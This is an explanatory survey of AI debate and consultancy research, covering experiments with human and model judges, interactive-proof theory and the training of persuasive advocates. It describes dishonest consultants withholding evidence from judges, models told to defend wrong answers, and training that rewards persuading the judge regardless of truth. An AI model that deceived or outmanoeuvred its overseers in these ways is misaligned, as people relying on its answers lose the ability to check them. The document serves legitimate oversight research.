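Honest consultants can't easily prove that nothing is missing, either. In one session, a consultant truthfully argued that no woman in a story holds a higher position than servant. The consultant offered to paste in the whole text, then realised that it ran to 6,500 words, not 6,500 characters. Quoting an average story in the study in full would take 56 speeches, and the judge would lose about 2.75 points from the time penalty alone, compared with only 1 point for guessing at the start. In that session, the judge accepted the answer with 98% confidence, but remarked that the consultant could have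 left out key evidence.

The judge's questions also help the consultant. Advocates in this study saw the judge's comments and current probabilities after every round. An honest advocate can use this feedback to clear up a misunderstanding, but a dishonest one learns from it which doubts to address next.

### Asking questions or reading a transcript

In the study by Khan and colleagues, human judges questioned the advocates between rounds in *interactive* sessions and read a finished transcript in *static* ones. The static debates contained no questions, but the static consultancies included questions from GPT-4-Turbo. For consultancy, the experiment therefore compares asking one's own questions with reading a model's questions. It doesn't show how judges would do with a consultant whom nobody questioned.

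In debate, judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. The researchers found this surprising, since a judge who can ask questions can direct the debaters to the points that seem most uncertain. Perhaps the debaters were already covering those points, because each had a reason to raise whatever weakened the other side's case.

Judges in consultancy were right 78% of the time across the static and interactive settings, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two. The evidence for debate's advantage was weaker in the interactive setting (*p* = 0.048) than in the static one (*p* = 0.001), which may mean that people got slightly more out of consultants than GPT-4-Turbo did. If the sessions were split about equally and the *p*-values come from an ordinary two-sided comparison of proportions, they imply that judges were right in roughly 77% of static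 consultancies and 81% of interactive ones. On that estimate, asking their own questions raised judges' accuracy by about four of the eleven percentage points that separated static consultancy from debate.

The human consultancies run by Michael and colleagues support the same conclusion. Judges could keep asking questions for as long as they were willing to accept the penalty, yet they were ten percentage points less accurate than the judges of human debates. An opponent added those ten points for judges who could already ask questions.

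Questions may still make debates easier to run. In pilot sessions without them, Michael and colleagues found that debaters weren't sure whether they had answered a point, and that judges were sometimes left confused about basic things. But when Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo put questions to the debaters, model judges became less accurate on a set of 400 story questions.

### More rounds with a consultant

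The best evidence that questioning helps comes from the same study's model judges. When Khan and colleagues extended consultancies to as many as six rounds, with GPT-4-Turbo asking questions between rounds, accuracy rose with the number of rounds. Extra rounds of debate did not increase accuracy, and weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate after the second round.

Both correct and incorrect consultants became less persuasive as the rounds went on, so accuracy must have risen because the incorrect ones lost more persuasiveness. The researchers suggest that asking questions made the judge less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to go along with whatever the consultant said.

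A less deferential judge could become more accurate even if the questions drew out nothing new. A judge who agrees with 97% of correct consultants and 89% of incorrect ones would be only 54% accurate, because agreeing with almost everybody barely separates the two groups. If the judge became warier and agreed with 85% of correct consultants and 65% of incorrect ones, accuracy would rise to 60%. The evidence in the transcripts may already have favoured the honest consultants, but the judge may have been too agreeable to use it. However, each extra round also added a speech that could contain new quotes, so the experiment can't separate the effects of wariness and more evidence.

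Kenton and colleagues also used model judges, but found no significant change in accuracy when they cut consultancies from three turns to one, which leaves the judge little chance to get a question answered. They describe this as consistent with the results of Khan and colleagues, but that is true only of the debate results, not the consultancy results. The consultancy results may differ because most of Kenton and colleagues' nine tasks show the judge all the evidence, so there is no hidden passage to ask for, and because they stopped at three turns rather than six.

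Elasky and colleagues let the judge ask questions in preliminary runs with Qwen3.5-122B, found no significant effect on accuracy and dropped the questions. Their judge could already read the entire solution, and their consultant was defending an answer it had produced itself, so questions had less to expose. The evidence for questioning model consultants therefore comes from one set of stories and from models from 2023. Newer models may be better both at asking questions as judges and at evading them as consultants.

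### An interrogation that worked

Michael and colleagues published one consultancy in which a judge got the truth out of a dishonest human consultant. In the story, "Muck Man", changelings are people whose bodies doctors have altered to suit other planets. The question was what the main benefit of becoming one is. The consultant had to argue for superhuman powers, but the correct answer was efficient labour and reduced prison sentences. The judge initially gave the correct answer a 55% probability.

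The consultant's opening speech included a sentence fragment, "advantages of changeling bodies were greater", from around word 840. The judge asked for the surrounding text, in case the advantages concerned labour. The consultant ignored this request. When the judge asked again, the consultant supplied only the words before the fragment and said the whole paragraph was about powers.

In the same turn, the judge had asked for examples of superhuman powers. The consultant gave good ones, such as gliding between tall trees and jumping like a grasshopper in double gravity. The judge's confidence in the correct answer dropped from 50% to 30%, then to 25% two speeches later. Up to this point the questions had done more harm than good, because asking for examples let the consultant choose the most favourable material.

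The judge then asked the consultant for the text between two passages the consultant had already quoted. The consultant skipped the start of that gap and quoted a law that let convicts shorten their sentences by working as changelings. The judge noticed that words 844 to 866 were still missing and asked for them ahead of three other stretches of text. The consultant quoted two parts of them, about planetary development companies and about high pay attracting few people, but left out the seven words in between.

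By now the judge was 60% confident in the correct answer but had not seen those words. The judge demanded the full quote, and the consultant gave it: "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge's confidence rose to 90%. Before finishing, the judge set out the case for the other answer and asked whether anything was wrong with it. The consultant replied with an argument about the main character's motives, and the judge's confidence stayed at 90%.

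The whole session took nine speeches. Even after the time penalty, the judge scored about −0.55, against an average of −1.24 for human consultancies.

This judge used the word numbers to identify exactly which words were missing and asked for them three times. The judge of "The Cool War" asked questions over even more speeches but never asked for the rest of the quote that the consultant had cut short for lack of space. The "Muck Man" consultant could not have blamed lack of space, since the quotes in the speech that left out the seven words came to about 320 characters and the limit was 500.

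The dishonest consultant had to choose between looking evasive and revealing the sentence, but an honest consultant had a much easier time with the same kind of question. In a session on "The Soul Eaters", the judge asked what came between two quotes, one about a crewman cutting a spaceship's jets and the other about its magnetic plates. The consultant answered that there was only a full stop. The judge's confidence in the correct answer rose from 41% to 90% after that speech, though the speech also dealt with several other questions.

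The "Muck Man" judge was also lucky that the damaging words came almost immediately after the fragment the consultant most wanted to use. If they had been 2,000 words away, the judge would probably not have found them by filling in the gaps around the consultant's quotes.

### Questions that bind a liar

After months of practice, participants in the study by Michael and colleagues recommended that judges ask for particular passages by number, including random ones from parts of the story the consultant hadn't covered. They also suggested asking for evidence *against* the other answer, because a consultant asked for evidence supporting it can say the story has none. Finally, they advised telling the consultant what the opposing case might be, so that the consultant would look harder for evidence to disprove it and perhaps expose a lie.

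The transcripts suggest that a question constrains a dishonest advocate when the judge can check the answer and the advocate could not have prepared for the question. An advocate can easily handle a question with only one of these properties. When the judge of "The Cool War" asked for the story's opening and closing passages, the judge could check that the consultant had supplied them, but any consultant can expect this request. Later the judge asked for Pashkov's thoughts about the arms sale. The consultant may not have expected that, but quoted the exchange about disturbances near the United States for the third time, and the judge could not check whether the story contained anything better.

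A request to fill a gap has both properties. The judge can use verified text and word numbers to check whether the consultant has complied, and chooses the gap after the consultant has committed to the quotes on either side of it. However, a consultant who expects such requests can prepare by quoting only passages with harmless surroundings. That would weaken some false cases, since the most useful quotes may be next to damaging ones, but most of the story would still go unexamined.

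Choosing passages at random makes preparation much harder, but it rarely finds a single decisive line. "The Cool War" is about 7,500 words long, and a 500-character passage covers about 100 of them. One random request has about a 1 in 75 chance of reaching a given line, and ten requests have about a 13% chance. Complexity theorists have designed random checks with proven guarantees, but those depend on a mathematical structure that a short story doesn't have.

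The same problem arises when the judge can see everything. Suppose a consultant says a program is correct. The judge can pick an input, ask the consultant what the program will output, and run the program to check the answer. The consultant cannot prepare for an input that the judge has not yet chosen. But if the program fails only on rare inputs, the judge will probably pick one on which it works. An opponent who has found the fault can name an input that triggers it, just as an opponent who had read "Muck Man" could have quoted the seven missing words in the first round.

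## Single-prover and two-prover proofs as a formal comparison

The judge in the "Muck Man" session found the damaging sentence partly by luck. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied how a weak questioner can reliably catch a far more powerful adviser in a lie, whatever the adviser does. They call the adviser a *prover*, the questioner a *verifier* and the exchange an *interactive proof*. The prover corresponds to a consultant and the verifier to a judge, except that the prover may have unlimited computing power and the verifier is an algorithm that executes its instructions without error.

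An interactive proof has to meet two conditions, set out in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026). *Completeness* means that for every true claim, an honest prover who follows the protocol convinces the verifier. *Soundness* means that for every false claim, no prover can convince the verifier with more than a small probability, whatever strategy it uses. In the earlier terms for consultancy, completeness sets a minimum for *c*, the rate at which the judge agrees with correct consultants, and soundness sets a maximum for *d*, the rate of agreement with incorrect ones. But soundness is a much stronger condition than a low average, because it has to hold for each false claim and every way of arguing for it, so the judge can count only on its own randomness.

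### One false entry among 1,024

Suppose a charity has made 1,024 payments and kept a receipt for each. The judge has time to look at only a few receipts. A consultant who has seen them all states a total that is £810 too high and gives the judge a ledger that adds up to that total. The ledger is accurate except that it lists payment 700 as £900, when the receipt is for £90.

Adding up the ledger does not expose the lie. Checking one receipt at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing it. The judge has to check 512 different receipts for an even chance of finding it, and 973 for a 95% chance. A careful liar alters only one payment, because spreading the £810 over several would make the lie easier to catch.

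With an opponent, the judge needs to check only one receipt. The judge asks the first debater for the total of payments 1 to 512 and the total of payments 513 to 1,024, and checks that the two add up to the disputed figure. If that figure is false, at least one of the two totals must be false, and the opponent picks out a false one. The first debater then splits that half in the same way. The opponent disputes payments 513 to 1,024, then 513 to 768, then 641 to 768, and after ten steps only payment 700 is left, so the judge checks its receipt. A list of a million entries would take 20 steps. Irving and colleagues use the same halving to settle how many prime numbers there are below some limit, where the judge finishes by testing a single number.

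The liar can't escape by moving the error around, because the opponent next disputes the half that contains it. An honest first debater is safe because true figures will match the receipt whichever half the opponent picks. But if the opponent is colluding with the liar or can't tell which half is false, the opponent may dispute a correct half, and the judge will then see a matching receipt and accept a false total.

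### A question that only an honest consultant can answer

For some problems, a judge can catch a lone consultant's false claims just as reliably. The standard example concerns networks of points joined by lines. Two networks have the same shape if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A consultant can prove that they have the same shape by supplying the renaming. Proving that they differ seems harder, because the judge would have to rule out every renaming, and even 20 points can be renamed in more than two billion billion ways.

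Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found a way around this in the 1980s. The judge secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two networks, shuffles its labels at random, and asks the consultant which network it came from. Suppose the networks show who knows whom among four people. In one, the people form a chain, and in the other, a star, with one person who knows the other three. Shuffling the names can't turn a star into a chain, so an honest consultant always answers correctly.

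Now suppose that both networks are chains, with the names in a different order, and the consultant falsely claims that their shapes differ. Four names can form 12 different chains, and shuffling makes each of them equally likely whichever network the judge started with. The consultant can only guess which network it was, and will be right half the time. The liar's chance of surviving ten checks is therefore 1 in 1,024, the same as the judge's chance of catching the liar with one check in the ledger.

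The coin flip must stay private because a consultant who saw it could answer correctly without being able to tell the networks apart. The judge can then check an answer that the consultant could not prepare in advance, as with the best questions in the "Muck Man" session.

### What each arrangement can decide

Theorists compare these arrangements by the hardest problems the judge can settle with each. They model a judge of limited ability as an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

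| Who advises the judge | Class of problems | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| One prover, who sends one message and takes no questions | NP | Problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that is easy to check, such as a seating plan that keeps all enemies apart |
| One prover, whom the judge questions | PSPACE | Problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether the first player can force a win in a game of limited length |
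| Two debaters with opposing claims | PSPACE | The same problems |
| Two cooperating provers, whom the judge questions separately | NEXP | Problems whose proofs may be exponentially long |

Debate gets its power from turn-taking. With one message, the judge can settle whether some argument holds up. Adding a reply lets the judge settle whether some argument holds up against every possible reply, and each further turn adds another layer of this kind. Irving and colleagues show that debates with a fixed number of turns reach only an intermediate complexity class, while debates whose number of turns grows with the length of the question reach PSPACE.

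In the last row, both provers want the judge to accept, so neither opposes the other. But they can't communicate, like suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. Keeping a false story consistent is harder when neither knows what the other has been asked.

Worst-case power alone therefore gives no reason to prefer debate to a well-questioned consultant. Questioning one prover extends what the judge can verify from NP to PSPACE, which theorists believe is a much larger class. Setting a second prover against the first, as in debate, extends it no further, though questioning two provers separately does. But these classes don't measure how much work each protocol takes or what kind of problem it can start from, and one-prover and two-prover protocols differ greatly in both.

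### How a lone consultant can prove a total

Single-prover proofs depend on algebra to reach PSPACE. Suppose the consultant again gives a total for each half of the ledger, but nobody is there to say which half is false. If the ledger has one false entry and the judge picks a half at random at each of the ten steps, the judge has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it, no better than checking one receipt at random.

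Instead of choosing a half, the judge can mix the two. The judge picks a random number *r* and pairs payment 1 with payment 513, payment 2 with payment 514, and so on. Each pair becomes one new entry:

new entry = (1 − *r*) × first payment + *r* × second payment

This produces a list of 512 entries, whose total should be the same mixture of the two half-totals. If the consultant overstated the halves by *e*₁ and *e*₂, which sum to £810, the new total is wrong by

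(1 − *r*)*e*₁ + *re*₂

That expression is zero for at most one value of *r*. If the judge chooses *r* from a million possible values, the error almost always survives into the shorter list, wherever the consultant put it. The consultant then gives half-totals for the new list, and the judge mixes again. After ten rounds one number is left, and the chance that the error has vanished on the way is at most about 1 in 100,000. (To keep the numbers manageable, the protocol works with remainders after division by a large prime.)

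The judge still has to know what that last number should be. It is a mixture of all 1,024 payments, so computing it from the receipts would mean reading every one. The method saves effort only if a short algebraic formula generates the payments from their positions in the list, because the judge can then put the mixed position into the formula and compute the answer directly. A box of receipts has no such formula, but a precisely defined computation can be translated into formulas of this kind. The proof that a judge can verify answers to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single prover relies on that translation.

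### When only a person can judge an entry

Opinions have no such formula either. Suppose the 1,024 entries stand for the clauses of a contract, and each entry is 1 if a careful person would approve the clause and 0 if not. We can ask a person about clause 1 or clause 513, but not about a mixture of the two.

Theorists model human judgement as an *oracle*, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. A result *relativizes* if it holds whatever the oracle is. The debate theorem relativizes, but the theorems about a single questioned prover and about separated provers don't. The halving protocol works for the contract as it did for the receipts, because it ends with one ordinary question to one person. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute holds that an interactive-proof result has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

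Questioning can't make a lone consultant's advice reliable here. Suppose the consultant misreports one clause, chosen at random, and answers every question as an honest consultant would if that report were true. As long as the false report looks ordinary, the judge can expose it only by asking a person about that clause. With *k* human judgements, the chance of doing so is at most about *k* in 1,024, however cleverly the judge questions the consultant. Chen and colleagues cite a general theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, which rules out efficient single-prover proofs for all computations that consult an oracle.

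Chen and colleagues respond by narrowing the problem. They call a computation *robust* if its result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. For example, if 60% of the clauses are acceptable, a computation of whether most are acceptable is robust for ε = 5%, since changing 5% of the answers would still leave a majority. To reverse the result, a liar has to misreport more than 5% of the clauses, which is at least 52. One of the paper's protocols makes 2/ε random checks, or 40 in this case, and the chance that all 40 miss the false reports is about 13%. Repeating the process twice more reduces that chance to 0.2%.

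Random checks work only if the consultant has settled on the whole list before learning which entries the judge will check. Chen and colleagues' most efficient protocol for robust computations has the consultant first send a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which makes later changes detectable. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use rewinding, which is possible with an AI model but not with a person. Once the model has computed its list, the judge saves the model's state, asks for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for another. The model doesn't remember the first question, so it can't adapt its second answer to fit.

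Rewinding needs no cryptography. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage, partly because recent results found by AI cast doubt on some cryptographic assumptions. However, the judge must control everything the model can write to, since a model that kept notes elsewhere could remember the earlier questions. In their test, the judge consulted the oracle a median of about 76 times to check computations that called it up to 67 million times. The oracle was a small image classifier rather than a person, but the experiment shows how few oracle calls a judge can need to check a robust computation.

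Debate also works better when an advocate has to commit to a claim early. In a 2018 experiment, Irving and colleagues had an honest program and a lying one take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier, which saw only the six pixels they chose. The honest program won 74% of the time when any wrong verdict counted as a win for the liar, and 89% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit at the start.

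It is less clear how many important questions are robust. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes anyway, so a result that depends on a handful of judgements means little. But they take their main example, a legal contract, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who chose it because a single character can matter. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. The question of whether *every* clause is acceptable is not robust if only one clause is bad.

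Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority view. This protects against honest mistakes better than against lies. Suppose the list contains *m* people's answers about each of the 1,024 clauses. To hide one bad clause, a liar must falsify just over half of the answers about it, or about 1 in 2,048 of all the answers, however large *m* is. With 2/ε checks, the judge would need about 4,096 human judgements, four times as many as it takes to ask about each clause once.

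Debate's formal advantage is therefore greatest where one bad step among many decides the answer and only a person can recognise that step. But the judge has to assume that one of the debaters is honest. Chen and colleagues consider this the most worrying assumption in debate, and add that the two models also need equal abilities and a real incentive to oppose each other. Their own protocols assume nothing about the consultant's honesty.

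### How much work the honest side has to do

A protocol is of little use if telling the truth takes more computing power than anyone has. That could happen in the 2018 version of debate, so a dishonest debater might win because the honest one ran out of time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *doubly-efficient* protocols remove this problem for tasks that a person could check by reading every step. For a task of *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows as *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than the work of doing the task. The honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. When human judgements are consistent, the number of judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the task.

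In the simplest and most powerful version, one debater writes out every step, the other names a step that it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the ledger example, the opponent would write "payment 700", with no need for the ten halvings. This version requires *cross-examination*, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of each debater, and the judge can read selected parts of what they wrote. The idea of separate questioning comes from the proofs with cooperating provers. Earlier work had shown that cross-examination raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP.

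People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat a human judgement as a probability. In their example, one model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes a study and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would call it clearly flawed. If the other model disputes the prediction, raters examine the study, and the first model wins if the share who find it clearly flawed is close enough to three-quarters.

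The number of ratings needed grows with the square of *K*, which measures how far the final answer can shift when the probability behind every judgement shifts a little. It doesn't depend directly on the number of studies, but if small shifts add up from step to step, *K* can be as large as the number of steps, and the saving disappears. Even when *K* is fixed, the number of ratings can be huge. With the constants in the published protocol and *K* = 1, settling one dispute would take about 20 million ratings, though those constants were chosen for the proof rather than for practical use.

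Single-prover proofs can also limit the honest side's work, and Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum had already designed doubly-efficient ones for fully specified computations. The debate judge may still have less to do. For a calculation that needs *S* units of memory, the judge's work grows roughly in proportion to *S* in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' basic protocol, but with *S*² in the best general single-prover protocol they knew of in 2023. Guan and colleagues have since made the lone prover's work grow only in proportion to the size of the computation, provided that the computation is robust. For human judgements where a single error can change the result, debate remains the known way to keep the honest side's work manageable. However, the honest debater must be able to find the flaw in a dishonest opponent's argument, which the opponent can sometimes make infeasible.

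### Judges who make mistakes

In all these protocols, the judge carries out every check perfectly. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc drop that assumption. One model defends a fixed claim, and a person runs a series of checks and rejects the claim at the first failure. Suppose that a check, correctly run, passes a false claim with probability at most *b*, and that the person runs it correctly with probability at least *u*, whatever the model says. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

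1 − *u*(1 − *b*)

For a random receipt, *b* is 1,023/1,024. If *u* is 90%, the judge needs 3,407 passed checks to be sure that a false total has at most a 5% chance of acceptance. That is more than three times the number of receipts, because random draws repeat some receipts and each check adds very little evidence. The researchers' own example, a conference schedule with 100 requirements, needs 332 passed checks. A true claim has to pass all of them, and with a judge who is 90% reliable, the guaranteed minimum chance of that is practically zero.

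The network question does far better because *b* is only one half. With a judge who is 99% reliable, five rounds limit false acceptance to 3.3% and guarantee that a true claim passes at least 95% of the time. With a judge who is 90% reliable, getting false acceptance below 5% takes six rounds, and the guarantee for a true claim drops to 53%. Extra rounds make a liar less likely to succeed but give the judge more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. Halving the ledger has a similar weakness. It takes ten additions and a look at one receipt, and a judge who gets each step right 99% of the time gets all eleven right only about 90% of the time.

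Breaking a task into small checks can still reduce errors if each check is much easier than the whole task. The same paper compares multiplying two large tables of numbers in full with running five quick random tests on a proposed result. Under its assumptions about human error, the full calculation accepts a false result up to 6.2% of the time, and the five tests do so up to 3.3% of the time. The researchers chose the assumed human error rates for illustration and tested no people, so the example shows only that such an improvement is possible.

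### Where the analogy fails

Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies, and the experiments on consultancy and debate show how loose the analogy is. A false total guarantees that at least one entry is false, so checking entries can expose it, but a false answer about a story can be defended entirely with genuine quotations, as the consultant in "The Cool War" did. The program that verifies quotes runs an exact test, but arguments for true and false answers can both pass it. The judge must then weigh the argument as a whole, and nobody can put an upper bound on how often a false one will win.

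A judge without such a test may do well on one set of questions and badly on another. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one model questioned another with no prescribed checks. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers without revision and 15% of its incorrect ones. On 513 harder questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the incorrect ones. The difference on the harder questions could be due to chance, but the judge's acceptance was clearly no longer useful evidence that an answer was correct.

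The researchers also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions. Haiku accepted 6% of them, or 9% when Sonnet had instructions to keep up a convincing defence and knew that the judge was a smaller model. Those figures cover only two ways of lying, whereas a soundness guarantee would cover every way, including any that might work much better.

Repetition also improves formal protocols more reliably than it improves human judgment. A protocol that gives the right verdict 60% of the time on every question is good enough in theory, because running it 101 times with fresh random choices and taking the majority verdict raises that to about 98%. The 78% accuracy of human judges after consultancies is an average over questions, and a misleading set of quotes that fools one judge will often fool the next. A majority vote corrects mistakes that vary from judge to judge, but it makes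 the wrong verdict more likely on questions that most judges get wrong.

The experiments therefore don't contradict the theorem that one well-questioned prover can establish as much as two debaters. Judges could question the human consultants and still did worse with them than with human debaters, but none of their questions worked like the secret coin flip, whose result a liar can only guess.

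## How accuracy changes as advocates become more persuasive

A protocol that works when advocates lie clumsily may fail when they lie skillfully, so judges' accuracy with the models of 2023 and 2024 is weak evidence of how accurate they would be with better advocates. Researchers study this by making models more persuasive, measuring how much their persuasiveness changed, and checking whether judges then get more questions right. On the science-fiction stories, judges became more accurate as debaters improved but less accurate as consultants improved. The gain from better debaters is smaller on other tasks, and the harm from better consultants depends on how trusting the judge is at the start.

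### Two ways to make a model more persuasive

Khan and colleagues improved their advocates mainly without training them. Their most effective method was best-of-*N* sampling. In each round of a debate it works like this:

1. The debater writes *N* versions of its next argument, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the versions differ.
2. The quote-checking program marks the quotes in each version.
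3. Another model, the *preference model*, reads the debate so far with one version added. Like the judge, it cannot see the story. The opponent is still writing, so a stock reply takes the opponent's place: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
4. The preference model gives the probability that it would choose the debater's answer.
5. The version with the highest probability goes into the transcript, and the judge never sees the others.

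In one example, a debater had to argue that a story's narrator does not regard a man called Gorb, who claims to be an alien, as a hero. One version of the argument quoted the narrator's suspicions and his curt goodbye to Gorb, and the preference model gave it 99.98%. Another quoted a remark about an Earthman posing as an alien and got 95.4%. Both figures are high because the stock reply is easy to beat, but the odds still differ greatly, at about 6,500 to 1 for the first version and about 20 to 1 for the second.

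The other method, *critique-and-refinement*, improves a draft instead of choosing among drafts. A critic model that can read the story writes several short comments on the argument, a preference model picks the most helpful one, and the debater revises its argument. This worked less well, and when two GPT-4-Turbo debaters met, the one that chose the best of 4 arguments won 56.6% of the time against the one that revised after the best of 16 critiques. Critiques also made advocates of false answers concede more often, since a critic could ask for evidence that the story didn't contain.

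Both methods reward whatever persuades the preference model, without using the right answer, so they can reward qualities that have nothing to do with the truth. For example, GPT-4-Turbo favoured longer arguments when it judged debates, even if they were worse. Khan and colleagues therefore accepted only arguments of 70 to 150 words, so that debaters couldn't become more persuasive just by writing more.

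### Rating debaters without an answer key

A debater's win rate depends on whom it debates, so Khan and colleagues used Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win a share of their debates equal to

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

Equal ratings predict a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead predicts odds of 10 to 1, or 91%. The researchers chose the ratings that best predicted the observed win rates. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping sides the second time. The debater that won more than half of these debates was the more persuasive of the two, and this comparison didn't require knowing which answers were correct.

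The tournament had 20 debaters, built from several models with different amounts of sampling and critique. Each played four matches on 291 questions, judged by GPT-4-Turbo. The choice of model mattered more than the amount of sampling or critique. Claude 2.1, revising with 16 critiques, beat an unaided GPT-3.5-Turbo in 86.5% of debates, a gap of about 320 Elo points. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling beat the same model with best-of-4 in only 53.4% of debates, a gap of about 24 points, and led best-of-8 by about 3 points.

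To find out whether persuasiveness favours the truth, the researchers did need the answer key. They gave each debater one rating for arguing for correct answers and another for arguing for incorrect ones. Call the difference between them *A*, the advantage of having the truth on one's side. When two copies of the same model debate, the Elo formula predicts that

judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*A*/400))

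The 76% accuracy of model judges with best-of-16 debaters corresponds to an *A* of about 196 points. This formula does not include a debater's overall rating, so accuracy improves only if *A* grows. If a model becomes equally better at defending true and false answers, its rating rises but the judge's accuracy does not change.

### Opposite trends on the stories

Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and that this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. They also had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, and the correlation was strong. The trend also held when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates, even though neither had helped select the arguments.

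In the transcripts, stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes, while weaker debaters more often repeated quotes or made them up. This may explain the result, because a debater that learns to argue from genuine passages gains more when the story supports its answer.

The researchers measured consultants' persuasiveness by win rate, since a consultant has no opponent to be rated against. As *N* increased, incorrect consultants gained more than correct ones, and judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues think RLHF had already made the models good at defending true answers but poor at defending false ones, which left more room for improvement in defending false answers. Consistent with this, the preference model's ratings of the 16 versions in their debates varied much more when the debater was defending a false answer. Selection could therefore remove more poor arguments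 for false answers than for true ones.

The trend line for the consultancy results makes the decline in accuracy look more certain than it is. The researchers added a point at a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy, a result no consultant produced. The point is arithmetically correct, but it pulls the end of the line down whatever the real consultants did. The strongest consultants provide better evidence. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the judge agreed with them more than 90% of the time, which limits accuracy to 60%. With best-of-16 consultants, model judges were 54% accurate.

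The debate trend is also less certain for human judges. People were less accurate when the debaters were copies of Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo than when they were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. But their accuracy was very similar for the two weaker models, even though the model judges had rated those two 139 points apart and Claude 2.1 only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models probably differ in what persuades them.

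There is also little evidence that selection, rather than a better model, made human judges more accurate. Over several months of experiments with GPT-4 debaters, human accuracy on finished debates stayed between 86% and 92%, whether the debaters used no selection or best-of-16. Each experiment used different questions, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

### A toy model of the difference

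A toy model can show why more persuasive advocates might reduce judges' accuracy in consultancy without changing it in debate. The model's numbers are invented, and it leaves out nearly everything about real arguments.

Give the argument for the true answer a persuasive strength of 1 and the argument for the false answer a strength of 0. In consultancy, the judge tends to accept the consultant's answer if the argument is stronger than a threshold *t*. In debate, the judge tends to accept the stronger of the two arguments. Judges are inconsistent, so these are probabilities:

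chance of accepting a consultant = 1 / (1 + e^(−(strength − *t*)))

chance of choosing the true side in debate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(true strength − false strength)))

With a threshold of 0.5, the judge accepts 62% of correct consultants and 38% of incorrect ones, and so is 62% accurate. In debate, the judge is 73% accurate. Now suppose both arguments become more persuasive by the same amount and the judge's threshold stays at 0.5.

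| Strength added to both sides | Correct consultants accepted | Incorrect consultants accepted | Consultant win rate | Accuracy in consultancy | Accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 82% | 62% | 72% | 60% | 73% |
| 2 | 92% | 82% | 87% | 55% | 73% |
| 3 | 97% | 92% | 95% | 52% | 73% |

The added strength cancels out in debate because the judge considers only the difference between the sides. In consultancy, it pushes arguments for either side over the threshold, so the judge accepts almost every argument.

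A judge who raised the threshold to 3.5 would be 62% accurate again. But to know how far to raise it, the judge would have to know how convincing a consultant with a false answer can now be, and the judge can't learn that from one consultant's speech. In debate, the judge can compare the two opponents' speeches.

More persuasive consultants can also help a judge who starts out too suspicious. With a threshold of 3.5 and the original strengths of 1 and 0, the judge rejects nearly everyone and is only 52% accurate. Adding 3 to both strengths raises accuracy to 62%. In this model, the judge's accuracy falls as the consultants' win rate moves away from 50% in either direction.

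Two assumptions favour debate. The first is that comparing two arguments is no harder than assessing one. If the comparison made the judge's verdicts twice as noisy, accuracy in debate would be 62%, no better than consultancy at the start, although it would still stay constant as both sides improved. The second is that both sides improve equally. If the true argument gained 1 and the false argument gained 3, their strengths would be 2 and 3, and the judge would choose the true side only 27% of the time. Debate cancels out gains in persuasiveness that both sides share, but not any extra gain by the false side.

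### Training against a calibrated judge

Arnesen and colleagues provide a good test of the toy model because they trained their advocates and set the judge's starting threshold carefully. An untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although only half were right. They therefore fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from 851 debates and 760 consultancies, so that its stated confidence better matched how often it was right. They then kept this judge fixed while training the advocates.

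The advocates, copies of the small Llama 3 8B model, first learned to imitate speeches by human and GPT-4-Turbo advocates. They then practised persuading the judge, and the debaters did this by arguing against copies of themselves.

During practice, the model being trained wrote two versions of its first speech. It then continued separately from each one, writing two versions of its second speech each time. This produced four complete transcripts, and the judge gave its confidence in the model's answer for each. The score for a second speech was the judge's confidence for the one transcript that included it, and the score for a first speech was the average for its two transcripts. The consultants practiced the same way, but without an opponent.

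The researchers then used a modified form of Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a model to prefer one response to another. The ordinary method records only which speech was better. The modified one also uses the size of the difference, by turning two scores *r*₁ and *r*₂ into a target probability of preferring the first speech:

target = 1 / (1 + e^(−*γ*(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

For debaters, *γ* was 7, so if one speech left the judge 70% confident and the other 50%, the model learned to prefer the first with a probability of about 80%. Each of two training rounds added 7,512 pairs of speeches about 1,252 questions. The scores depended only on the judge's confidence, not on whether the answers were correct.

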